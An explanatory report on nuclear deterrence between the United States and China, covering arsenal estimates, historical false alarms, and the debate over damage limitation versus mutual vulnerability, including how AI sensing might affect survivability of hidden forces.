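# Strategic stability between the United States and China and the risk of accidental nuclear war in the AI era

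## Nuclear deterrence between the United States and China, and how a war could start by accident

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power feels pressure to strike first in a crisis or to build up its arsenal out of fear of a rival. The idea grew out of the Cold War, and analysts now also apply it to the United States and China. Their arsenals differ greatly in size, but each country could destroy many of the other's cities. No treaty limits either arsenal. China has never accepted a numerical cap, and New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026.

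Each government counts on some of its nuclear weapons surviving an attack so that it can retaliate. Artificial intelligence (AI) software that sifts satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound might make hidden weapons easier to find, and leaders might come to fear this whether or not it is true. Theory that predates this software helps explain how that could lead to a war, even one that nobody wanted.

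### When striking first looks better than waiting

Nuclear deterrence works when a government holds back from attacking because it expects unbearable retaliation. It therefore depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Counterforce attacks can weaken that capability because they target an opponent's nuclear weapons and command systems rather than its cities. The most ambitious kind is a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy so much of a rival's arsenal that the rival cannot retaliate effectively.

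Two imaginary countries, A and B, are in a severe crisis. Each has 100 warheads and measures its loss, crudely, by the number of warheads that land on it. A's leaders think there is a probability *p* that B is about to attack. If they wait, A loses 100 if B attacks and nothing if the crisis passes, so its expected loss is 100*p*. If they strike first and destroy a fraction *k* of B's warheads, B fires the rest, and A loses 100(1 − *k*). Striking first looks better to A whenever *p* is greater than 1 − *k*.

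Suppose A's strike would destroy only a tenth of B's weapons. Then A's leaders should wait unless they put the probability *p* that B is about to attack above 90%. If the strike would destroy nine tenths, they have reason to attack once *p* is just over 10%. The threshold falls because B's weapons are easier to destroy, even if A's leaders are no more aggressive. If A's weapons are equally exposed, B's leaders can make the same calculation, and A's leaders know this, which is a reason for them to raise their estimate of *p*. The economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Crisis stability, which is half of strategic stability, is the absence of this pressure to strike first.

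The other half is arms-race stability, which the same numbers illustrate. If a strike can destroy nine tenths of B's 100 warheads, ten survive. For 90 to survive again, B would need 900 warheads, assuming the attacker's success rate held. A's leaders would see a ninefold buildup and might not believe that B's intent was defensive.

This calculation treats ten warheads as a tenth as bad as a hundred, but ten warheads on ten cities would surely be much worse than that. If A's leaders think ten would do 80% as much harm as a hundred, the threshold rises from 10% back to 80%, and striking first again looks foolish in all but the most desperate crisis. They also would not know *k* in advance, since nobody has ever tried such an attack. Much of the American argument about counterforce depends on how many warheads would get through and how much it matters whether that number is ten or a hundred.

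Real rivals are seldom so evenly matched. If only B's weapons are vulnerable to a first strike, attacking first would not reduce the damage B suffers, because A could still retaliate in full. But if B waits, it may lose its ability to retaliate. That gives it a reason to disperse its forces early, or to launch at the first report of incoming missiles.

### Silos, trucks, submarines and bombers

How exposed a nuclear weapon is to attack depends mostly on where it is based. The best public description of both countries' forces is the Nuclear Notebook, a series that researchers at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publish in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Its American instalment, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), counts 400 Minuteman III missiles, each with one warhead, in 450 silos across five states. A silo is a hardened underground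 shaft that any rival can locate in satellite images. Its missile survives if the attacker has too few accurate warheads to cover every silo, or if the missile is launched before the attacking warhead arrives.

The United States has 14 ballistic missile submarines, which survive by staying hidden. They carry roughly 970 warheads, more than half of the country's deployed warheads. The submarines are the main reason hardly anyone thinks a disarming strike on the United States is possible. B-52 and B-2 bombers make up the third leg of the nuclear triad. About 300 bombs and cruise missiles are kept at their home bases, and crews do not normally fly with them. Another 100 or so bombs are at air bases in Europe.

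In 2020 China had 18 silos for its old liquid-fuelled DF-5 missiles. Since then it has been building 30 more for the DF-5 and 320 for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch faster. The 320 silos are in three desert fields, at Yumen, Hami and Yulin. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) calls this construction, together with new bases for mobile missiles, the largest ever expansion of China's arsenal. The new silos stand about three kilometres apart, so an attacker would probably have to aim at each one separately.

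China's older way of protecting its nuclear missiles from attack is to put them on mobile launchers, which are trucks that can move, hide and fire the missiles. China has about 130 of these launchers for intercontinental missiles. Another 300 carry the DF-26, which can reach Guam and takes either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. About 100 nuclear warheads are probably set aside for the DF-26.

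Six Chinese submarines carry 12 missiles each, but they are noisy, and in wartime China would probably keep them in protected waters close to home. Their base is on Hainan, in the South China Sea, and even their newest missile, with a range of about 10,000 kilometres, cannot reach the continental United States from there. It can reach the northwest of the country from the Bohai Sea, much further north. The bomber force is small, with perhaps 20 aircraft carrying one missile each, and covers only regional targets.

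The two forces differ in readiness as much as in size. The United States keeps its silo missiles and the missiles on its submarines at sea armed, while China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues argue that this is good enough for retaliation. They reason that an attack would probably follow weeks of tension, which would leave time to fit the warheads, and that even a large nuclear power could not stop some missiles from getting away because the launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain areas. One of the main disputes in this field is whether AI could change that judgment.

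### How many warheads, and how anyone knows

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used count in its yearbook. These are the estimates for January 2026 by Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*:

| Country | Deployed | In storage | Usable stockpile | Retired, not yet dismantled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
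| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | none | 620 |

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the FAS's running tally, has been updated with the same 2026 totals for these three countries. This agreement is only limited evidence that the totals are right, because the same small group of people produces the SIPRI figures, the FAS tally and the Nuclear Notebook. Outside checks vary in strength. In 2024 the American government disclosed that it had held 3,748 warheads in September 2023, just 40 more than the group had estimated. For Russia, US Strategic Command gave a figure of about 4,600 in March 2026, the first such disclosure in over three decades. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) then raised the group's own estimate to about 4,400, so the two numbers are not fully independent.

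China discloses nothing about the size of its stockpile. The other main source of estimates is the Pentagon's annual report to Congress. Its latest edition, from December 2025, put the stockpile in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024, as Air Force Times (2025) reported, and noted that production had slowed. China had been adding about 100 warheads a year since 2020, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

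The FAS group cannot reach the Pentagon's total by counting launchers alone. To get to 620, it has to assume that about 150 warheads belong to missiles in the new silos and about 19 more are for missiles yet to arrive. Without those, the count would be about 450. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos with missiles. The researchers found no sign of widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, but it may have happened when no commercial satellite was photographing the silos. So about a quarter of the 620 depends on a US intelligence judgment that outsiders cannot check.

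Forecasts are even less certain. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. From 620 at the start of 2026, that would take 75 to 95 new warheads a year, depending on when in 2030 the deadline falls, but SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025. The forecast seems to assume that the growth rate of 2019 to 2023 will continue. The same assumption once produced a projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which the Pentagon has left out of its last three reports. Korda (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the newest edition focuses on new information and repeats less from earlier ones, so the projection's absence from one report would prove little, but its absence from three in a row is harder to explain by a change in format.

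Some American officials give higher estimates. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes the head of Strategic Command at the time, who expected China's stockpile to at least triple by 2035, and President Trump, who said in October 2025 that China would be equal in five years. Tripling would bring China to roughly half the present American stockpile. Equality by 2030 looks unachievable, because the plutonium and enriched uranium that China is thought to hold would support about 1,000 warheads, and building many more would require new production. American forecasts have also been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon estimated that it had a number in the low 200s.

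China's nuclear buildup is evident from its visible missile silos, but its purpose is disputed. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) ties it to Chinese leaders' changing judgment of who their main adversary is.

### Four ways a nuclear war could begin

An accidental nuclear war is one that begins because of a false alarm, a malfunction, an unauthorised act or a misread signal. For example, a president might believe a false warning of incoming missiles and launch a nuclear strike in response.

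Accidental war also includes unauthorised use, in which someone with control of a weapon fires it without an order. This needs a different remedy, because it can happen even when the warning system works perfectly. Submarines are the usual worry, because their crews have both missiles and warheads and are far from higher command. American officials have privately said that Chinese submarines on patrol now carry nuclear warheads, though nobody has confirmed it. If they do, China's leaders, who have historically been reluctant to give the armed services warheads at all, need ways to communicate with submerged crews and to stop them from launching without orders.

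Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately uses nuclear weapons in response to an action that the other side did not mean as a nuclear threat. In a war over Taiwan, for example, China might fire a conventionally armed DF-26, a missile that can also carry a nuclear warhead, at an American base on Guam. American officers could see the missile but not what was inside it, and Washington might respond with a nuclear weapon. It might also attack the launchers earlier, when it saw crews preparing to fire. Inadvertent escalation overlaps with accidental war when the trigger is a misread signal. But the missile in this example is real, so sensors that only confirmed its existence would not help. The United States creates a similar ambiguity when it deploys nuclear-capable and conventional-only B-52s together.

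A nuclear war could also start deliberately. The Pentagon thinks China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in a conventional war over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power, although China's declared policy is never to do so. The United States makes no such promise, and in its last full policy review, in 2022, it kept the option open for "extreme circumstances".

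### From detection to order

Leaders detect attacks and give orders through a system of sensors, networks and command posts called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In the United States, satellites usually detect the heat of rocket exhaust within a minute or two of launch. Ground radars detect the missiles or their warheads later, once they rise above the horizon. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre, judge whether the signals are real. If they think so, senior commanders and then the president join a conference call. Only the president can order a launch, and he does so by choosing from prepared options and proving his identity with a code. The Pentagon then sends a short encrypted message to the launch crews, who check it against their own codes. At least two people must act together to fire.

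Russia and China have different safeguards. In Russia, one of two senior defence officials must countersign the president's order, according to Kristensen and colleagues. In China, the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, controls launches. Missile units move through several alert levels before they receive a preparatory order and then a formal order to launch. Designated base commanders gain the authority to fire only near the end of this process, and they must still wait for the formal order.

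The chain has failed at both ends. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, at the bomber and missile headquarters in Nebraska, and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A training scenario designed to look real had entered the live warning system; most accounts say it was on a tape. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. About ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

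Officers ended the alarm after about six minutes by checking the raw data. They contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected anything. NORAD later built a separate site for its tests so that exercise software would no longer run alongside the live warning system. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to President Carter about the danger. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in an internal memo that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

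The check worked because the error had entered after the sensors. Four years later, the error came from the sensors themselves. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the data. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

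Petrov had minutes to advise his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't trust the system because it was new. Ground radars showed nothing, although it was too early for them to rule out an attack. He later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. No missiles came, and investigators eventually concluded that the system had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

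Popular accounts that credit Petrov with saving the world probably overstate his role. He had no authority to launch, and Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would not have fired on a satellite report alone. But a different officer might have sent a confirmed warning to frightened superiors with only a few minutes to think, and it is hard to be sure what they would have done. Petrov dismissed the alarm partly because he believed a real attack would involve many more missiles. One person's belief is a fragile safeguard, particularly if a future attacker might begin with only a handful.

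In both cases people had time to check again. Launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed, removes most of that time. A government prepared to absorb the first strike can wait for a nuclear explosion, which no software fault or cloud can imitate. Under launch on warning, it must detect the attack, decide and fire while the incoming missile is still in flight, which takes about half an hour between continents and much less from a submarine close to the coast. It cannot recall a ballistic missile after launch. The main protection is a rule that two independent kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radar, must both detect the attack before the government fires.

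The United States and Russia both keep the ability to launch this way. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards the same ability, called "early warning counterstrike". By the Pentagon's account, Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and large ground radars can probably confirm the report. Kristensen and Korda note that this would resemble the American and Russian two-sensor arrangement. Chinese troops practised something similar in November 2021, when a missile battalion in an exercise learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. It is unclear from Chinese accounts whether the unit was nuclear.

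Kristensen and colleagues doubt that any of this proves a change of policy, since fast launch drills and better radars would also suit a country that only wanted to move its missiles to safety in a crisis. China also cannot launch a nuclear missile on warning while the warhead is stored in a tunnel elsewhere, as nearly all of its warheads still are. The Pentagon expects China to hold many of its warheads at higher readiness by 2030.

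## Two American positions: limiting damage and accepting mutual vulnerability

Nearly everyone in the American debate wants to deter a Chinese nuclear attack, but they disagree about what the United States should be able to do if deterrence fails. One camp favours damage limitation, which means being able to destroy or intercept as many enemy warheads as possible, even if some get through. The other would accept mutual vulnerability, a relationship in which each side can devastate the other after absorbing an attack, whether or not either side admits it.

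In one of the fullest studies of damage limitation as it applies to China, the political scientist Charles Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter distinguish it from deterrence by the choice a leader faces (Glaser and Fetter 2016). Deterrence works on a leader who is deciding whether to do something that might bring nuclear retaliation. Damage limitation matters once a leader already believes that a massive attack may be coming. That leader can either wait and possibly suffer a first strike, or attack first and certainly suffer a weaker, retaliatory one.

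### The case for limiting damage

Deterrence might fail, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 suggest. According to Global Security Review, supporters of damage limitation think it would be irresponsible to have no means of fighting the war that followed. Some claim only modest benefits for it. *Optimal Deterrence*, Acton's 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, which opposes counterforce, quotes a study group convened by Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. The group, which included former officials, conceded that the country would still suffer death and destruction on a scale its leaders would find unacceptable, but saw moral value in saving some lives "even amidst catastrophe".

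The number of deaths depends on how many warheads land. Losing two cities would be a catastrophe for a country, but most of its people, hospitals and farms would remain. If it lost twenty, it might not recover in anything like its present form. Glaser and Fetter oppose damage limitation, but they also think the difference between one warhead and ten on American cities would be substantial, and that the difference between ten and a hundred probably would be too.

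The argument about allies is probably the most influential. The United States promises to defend Japan and other allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, a policy called extended deterrence. Chinese leaders may doubt that a president would order a nuclear strike, because China could respond by destroying American cities. Damage limitation is supposed to reduce that doubt. If an all-out war would do less damage to the United States, its president has more reason to risk one for an ally, and Chinese leaders who understand this should take American threats more seriously. The effect should be greater for allies than for American territory, because few people doubt that a country would retaliate for a massive attack on itself.

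China's buildup has also led Americans to argue about how many weapons they need. American planners used to buy enough weapons to strike Russia's forces and treated China as "a lesser included case". Franklin Miller, one of the architects of American nuclear strategy, now wants a force that can threaten both countries' key assets, separately and together. Glaser and Fetter estimated that attacking the 20 or so silos China had in 2016 would take 40 Minuteman III missiles, or two warheads per silo. At the same rate, the 368 silos that China now has or is building would take 736 warheads, more than half of those on deployed American land-based and submarine missiles. Unless planners could tell empty silos from full ones, they would have to target them all.

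Damage limitation has long been US policy in some form. The government publicly listed it among its nuclear goals in the early 1960s. It dropped the goal from its declared doctrine as Soviet forces grew, but kept building weapons that could destroy those forces. According to Acton, the Biden administration promised to keep the ability to reduce what adversaries could do with their nuclear weapons. The first Trump administration had gone further, speaking of "preventing further nuclear employment" after a large-scale attack.

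Some analysts outside government want a larger force to carry out this policy. In an essay in *Defense Dossier* (Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues, 2026), former Pentagon official Mark Schneider points out that Russia and China together have far more warheads than the United States, and that about 2,000 of the American warheads are inactive and do little for deterrence today. He would roughly double the number of deployed strategic warheads by "uploading", or loading stored warheads onto missiles and bombers that have room for them. Kyle Balzer of the American Enterprise Institute also supports uploading in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026). Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study and plan for uploading the Minuteman III missile.

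People who hold this position have good reason to welcome AI that finds targets. Schneider relies on a 2012 Heritage Foundation estimate that the United States needed 2,700 to 3,000 deployed strategic warheads, about twice what it has, to threaten "hardened and mobile targets with high confidence". Mobile targets require more warheads because planners who know only roughly where a launcher is have to spread several warheads over the area. If they have no idea where it is, extra warheads don't help. Software that pinpointed launchers would let a strike destroy more of an arsenal with fewer weapons, which could even weaken the argument for a larger force.

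### The case for accepting vulnerability

The theory behind the opposing position comes largely from Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis. Schelling argued in the 1960s that a crisis between nuclear powers is a competition in taking risks. Neither leader can sensibly threaten to start an all-out war on purpose, but either can take steps that might lead to one, and the leader who will tolerate more risk tends to prevail. Jervis applied this to arsenals, arguing that once each side can destroy the other no matter who fires first, having more warheads brings little usable advantage.

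Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described this on the 80,000 Hours podcast as a "balance of nerves" that matters more than the balance of power. He noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on issues that matter enough to Russian leaders.

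A supporter of damage limitation can reply that resolve depends partly on expected losses, because a president who expects to lose three cities will probably run more risks than one who expects to lose three hundred. Glaser and Fetter accept the logic but think it applies only when the remaining damage is small compared with what is at stake. They cite a 1960s memorandum to President Johnson in which the secretary of defense, Clark Clifford, considered a first strike combined with missile defences. If these could cut American deaths from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million, he wrote, the Soviets would "lose their deterrent". Glaser and Fetter ask what a president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths that he would not do at the risk of 120 million, and it is hard to think of an example.

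On this view, a few surviving warheads are enough to deter. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". A single Chinese missile submarine could do that if it survived and came within range.

When Glaser and Fetter applied this reasoning to China, about 45 Chinese missiles could reach American cities. They expected an American strike to destroy nearly all the missiles in silos. It would miss the 25 or so on trucks if China had dispersed them early in the crisis and operated them well. About 20 would launch successfully. Missile defences might stop half of those, but far fewer if China used decoys and attacked the radars. They concluded that China could win this contest if it took the right measures.

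They gave more weight, though, to the small benefit of damage limitation. Deterrence of attacks on American territory was already strong, so it could add little. In Asia, they thought American and allied conventional forces could keep China from winning a major war, and the danger of nuclear escalation would further deter it. They also warned that Chinese leaders who feared a disarming strike might use a few nuclear weapons early or launch on poor information, and that American efforts to keep a nuclear advantage would sour relations and make a crisis more likely.

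Their forecast of China's forces was too low. They relied on a projection of about 100 mobile intercontinental missiles by 2030, but China already has more launchers than that, as well as hundreds of new silos that the projection did not include. This larger force strengthens their technical argument. Their confidence in conventional defence looks less justified after ten more years of Chinese military growth, and if it is misplaced, the United States would depend more on nuclear threats to protect its allies.

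Resolve may not favour Washington either. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, Elbridge Colby (2026), the Pentagon's policy chief, warned that strategy could not assume it did, and that the adversary might be more resolved in many plausible wars, especially those close to its territory. If he is right, the United States can take little comfort from Schelling's theory over Taiwan, because China may be willing to run the greater risk.

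Brendan Green and Austin Long, two scholars of nuclear strategy, disputed the technical judgment as well. In a 2017 exchange, they argued that damage limitation was vital to American strategy and would be far more achievable in a long arms race than Glaser and Fetter allowed. Glaser and Fetter had already admitted that the Soviet Union, which also had every reason to operate its forces in ways that would let them survive, often failed to do so.

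### More targets, more warheads

Acton applies the argument against counterforce to the current dispute over the size of the American arsenal. He argues that enemy nuclear weapons, as the most numerous targets in American plans, largely determine how many warheads the United States thinks it needs. If China builds more missiles, American planners need more warheads to target them. Because those warheads are meant to destroy Chinese and Russian forces, both countries worry that their forces are less likely to survive, and they build more. An American force large enough to strike both countries at once would also look to each of them like an attempt to gain superiority over it.

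Acton would break the cycle by no longer aiming American weapons at nuclear forces, their command systems or national leaders. The weapons would instead threaten conventional forces and the industry that supports them, which are almost certainly targets already. The number of these targets does not grow when China builds another silo. He thinks deterrence would not suffer, because a full-scale attack on them would still destroy China or Russia as a functioning state.

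He also doubts that the United States could win an arms race. He estimates that it could deploy about 1,000 more warheads fairly soon, mostly by loading them onto existing missiles, but further large increases would probably have to wait until the early 2040s. The last of the new Columbia-class submarines is due in about 2040, and production of the Sentinel, the missile that will replace the Minuteman, may run until 2050. Sentinel's estimated development cost is already 81% over its original budget.

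Schneider makes a buildup sound much cheaper, citing a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that the Pentagon could raise warhead loadings to 3,500 for about $100 million in one-off costs. The two accounts are compatible because that figure covers putting existing warheads on existing missiles and bombers, which have limited room. A government that expected one round of competition might find this a bargain, but if China responded with more missiles, the next round would require new submarines, missiles and factories.

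A weakness in Acton's account of the cycle is that the American stockpile was not growing when China began its rapid expansion, so China was not simply matching American numbers. Chinese planners may have been responding to American accuracy, sensors and missile defences, in which case restraint in warheads alone might not reassure them, or they may have had other aims altogether. Acton expects Beijing and Moscow to disbelieve an American promise to stop targeting their weapons at first, but hopes that years without a buildup would persuade them.

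### A strike that destroys nine tenths of an arsenal

Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, about as many as China, and an American first strike destroys 90% of them. For simplicity, assume also that every warhead can reach the United States, which is not true of China's, that each has a yield of 300 kilotons, and that no missile defence works. Glaser and Fetter put missile reliability at 80%, so a fifth of the surviving missiles fail. They measure destructive power in equivalent megatons, because tripling a bomb's yield less than triples the area it destroys. A 300-kiloton warhead counts as about 0.45 equivalent megatons.

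| Share destroyed | Warheads left | Warheads that arrive | Equivalent megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 480 | 216 |
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 22 |
| 98% | 12 | about 10 | about 4 |

Glaser and Fetter offer a range for what would count as meaningful damage limitation. The upper end is an attack of 40 equivalent megatons, which could kill about a fifth of the American population. The lower end is ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities. They chose the lower figure because such an attack on the largest cities would effectively end economic activity in areas that produce over a third of the country's output, and the collapse of power, communications and government might do far more harm than the explosions. A strike that destroys 90% of China's arsenal would meet the upper standard but leave far too many warheads to meet the lower one, which would require destroying about 98%.

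People who favour damage limitation emphasise the 432 warheads that would never land. Tens of millions more people would probably survive, which is an enormous good if the war was coming anyway. For those who accept mutual vulnerability, the 48 warheads that would still hit American cities matter more. They cannot imagine a president risking that for any gain, so they think the option of such an American strike would add little to American threats. They also argue that it would give Chinese leaders reason to fire early or to build many more warheads.

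One inequality can express both views. Let *q* be the probability of an all-out war if the United States lacks a damage-limiting capability, and *r* the probability if it has one. Let *h* be the harm from such a war after a successful strike, as a fraction of the harm without one. The capability lowers the expected harm only if *rh* < *q*, or *r*/*q* < 1/*h*.

If 48 warheads would do half as much harm as 480, the capability is worth having unless it doubles the chance of war. If they would do 80% as much harm, a one-quarter increase in the chance of war, such as from 4% to 5%, cancels the benefit. The chance of war could rise almost tenfold before the capability stopped being worthwhile only if harm were strictly proportional to the number of warheads. The formula also overstates the strike's benefit, since it assumes that the United States always strikes before China fires.

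Supporters would object that *r* might be lower than *q*, because a more frightening American force would make China more cautious. In that case the capability would reduce expected harm at any value of *h* up to 1, and the only argument against it would be its cost. Much of the disagreement is over whether *r* is higher or lower than *q*, which nobody can measure directly.

### Why Washington avoids the phrase

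In this example, China could devastate the United States even after losing nine tenths of its arsenal. Still, Washington has traditionally rejected Chinese requests to acknowledge mutual vulnerability. The Obama administration's 2010 policy review took no clear position on the issue. Glaser and Fetter quote the reaction of Chinese experts, who thought something must be seriously wrong in the relationship if Americans could not answer such a simple question.

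Acknowledging mutual vulnerability would be hard to reconcile with war plans that still target nuclear forces. Beijing might also take it as a sign that Washington would back down in a conventional war rather than risk escalation. The strongest objection concerns allies. If an American president declared that China could always destroy American cities, people in Tokyo might well ask whether he would risk those cities to protect theirs. Acton reports that American and allied officials often stress in private that counterforce is important to the American guarantee. If allies stopped believing in the guarantee, some might build their own nuclear weapons.

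Acton thinks new weapons rarely reassure allies for long. Owning a weapon does not prove that a president would use it to defend an ally, and he expects allies to welcome each new capability and then quietly ask for the next. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, think the credibility of American commitments will probably erode whatever Washington does. Allied governments can count Chinese missiles for themselves, so they already know that the United States is vulnerable. A formal statement acknowledging this might still alarm them more than the fact itself, particularly if they first heard about the statement from the news.

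Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar who used to work in Beijing, argued in *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China* (2022) that the competition would be much harder to contain if China felt compelled to build forces for managing escalation than it was when Beijing mostly wanted a basic, secure second strike. A country that wants only to retaliate can stop building once enough of its weapons would survive an attack, but there is no such obvious stopping point for a country that wants a suitable nuclear option at each stage of a regional war. By this reasoning, the United States could remove one of China's motives for building these more ambitious forces by accepting China's ability to retaliate. That would help less if Chinese leaders had already decided to build them, which China's buildup since 2022 makes more likely.

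An American official has since come close to the acknowledgement. At a conference in Omaha on 5 August 2026, Colby said that because both countries have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) notes that NBC News reported the same day that Colby and the head of Strategic Command were leading a review of nuclear strategy. According to NBC, they would put less emphasis on damage limitation and more on limited options, probably including new shorter-range weapons for a regional war.

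This is a different kind of acceptance from Acton's, since he thinks the low-yield weapons the United States already has are enough. Supporters of a larger force object for the opposite reason. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) explains that they believe small nuclear threats are credible only if the United States would also dominate a larger exchange, because otherwise China could answer by escalating. Wilkins (2026), in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, reported that Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley attacked the plans in November, arguing that leaders might find smaller weapons easier to use. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Colby told the Omaha audience that he had no policy change to announce and that the Pentagon would not publish the review. Outsiders may therefore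 not learn how far U.S. policy has changed.

### The facts in dispute

In *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*, Kingston Reif, who writes on nuclear policy for the Atlantic Council, thinks that whether the present American force is adequate depends on unresolved questions about China's plans, American objectives, and Russian and Chinese doctrine. American objectives are for Americans to choose, but the choice between damage limitation and mutual vulnerability also depends on facts, some of which are very hard to establish.

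The case for damage limitation depends partly on what share of China's weapons a strike could destroy after China had dispersed them in a crisis, and on whether a president could know that share beforehand with any confidence. It also depends on how much the harm grows between the tenth warhead and the fiftieth. Cold War estimates counted mainly blast, and later work on fire considerably raised the estimated deaths per warhead. Including the failure of power grids, ports and food supplies would probably push *h* closer to 1, which would weaken the case for damage limitation.

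The remaining questions are about how governments would behave. Allies might or might not stop relying on American protection if Washington admitted its vulnerability. Chinese leaders who feared for their arsenal might act more cautiously in a crisis, or they might prepare to fire sooner. It is also unclear whether they would stop expanding that arsenal if the United States stopped targeting their missiles. The answer depends on why they began expanding it.

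## The Chinese position on nuclear stability and American technology

The Chinese government has not publicly explained why its arsenal is growing so fast. Chinese experts mostly point to American sensors, precise conventional weapons and missile defences, which they think could together leave China unable to retaliate. Tong Zhao thinks the main reasons are political.

### What China promises

China's declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", known as no first use. It also promises unconditionally never to use or threaten to use them against countries that have none. It says it keeps only the minimum force its security requires and wants every country to give up nuclear weapons eventually. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that these principles have lasted for 30 years despite major changes in what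 China's forces can do.

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office, is the fullest recent statement of the policy and the country's first white paper on arms control in two decades. It accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking absolute strategic superiority. It calls for Washington to stop building global missile defences, such as the planned Golden Dome, and to stop stationing intermediate-range missiles in Asia. It describes the missile defences that China is itself developing as purely for self-defence.

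China wants a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, and it proposed a draft with Russia in 2008. It also objects to the use of commercial satellites in other countries' wars. Jiang (2025), who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, explains in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that this objection is largely about Starlink, the American network of internet satellites. Jiang writes that Starlink could quickly provide military communications and intelligence in a crisis, and might carry interceptors.

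On AI, the government wants humans to keep control of all relevant weapons systems. It promises not to join an AI arms race but continues to build AI into its own forces. For its nuclear forces, it lists improvements in early warning, command and control, rapid response, survivability and the ability to get missiles through defences.

The white paper gives no warhead numbers and does not mention the three silo fields. It still describes the force as "lean and effective", a phrase from the years when the arsenal was much smaller. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* says the white paper neither officially acknowledges the buildup nor gives an explicit reason for it.

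*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Center for Global Security Research, 2026) points out that Beijing has begun to describe its nuclear forces as safeguarding "overall global strategic stability". Robert Rust of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, takes such language as a tacit admission that China is expanding its arsenal. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025), he suggests that Beijing believes a more secure Chinese arsenal makes everyone safer because it makes a first strike on China less likely.

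### Why Chinese experts fear sensors more than warheads

Li Bin and Wu Riqiang, two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, set out the technical argument in detail in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (2024). The United States then had about 5,200 warheads and China about 500. They think China could not protect its weapons by having more of them than an American strike could cover, and that changing either arsenal by half would make little difference. China therefore has to hide some of its weapons, and the success of an American strike would depend mainly on intelligence about where they were.

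This is also why Li and Wu worry about American missile defence, even though it has only 44 to 64 interceptors. If the defenders fired four at each incoming warhead, 64 interceptors could engage 16 warheads. That is under 3% of China's present 620, but it would be 80% of what remained if an American first strike had left China with 20.

The result depends heavily on the first strike, which would have to destroy about 97% of the 620 warheads to leave only 20. If it destroyed 90%, 62 would survive and the interceptors could engage about a quarter of them. Li and Wu also accept that many interceptors could be wasted on decoys, though they think new radars are making decoys harder to design. A cheap decoy has to resemble a warhead only from the front, the side American radars have usually faced. The radar of THAAD, an American missile defence system in South Korea, would observe the backs of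 Chinese warheads flying towards the United States. China could make the backs of its decoys match too, but at extra cost.

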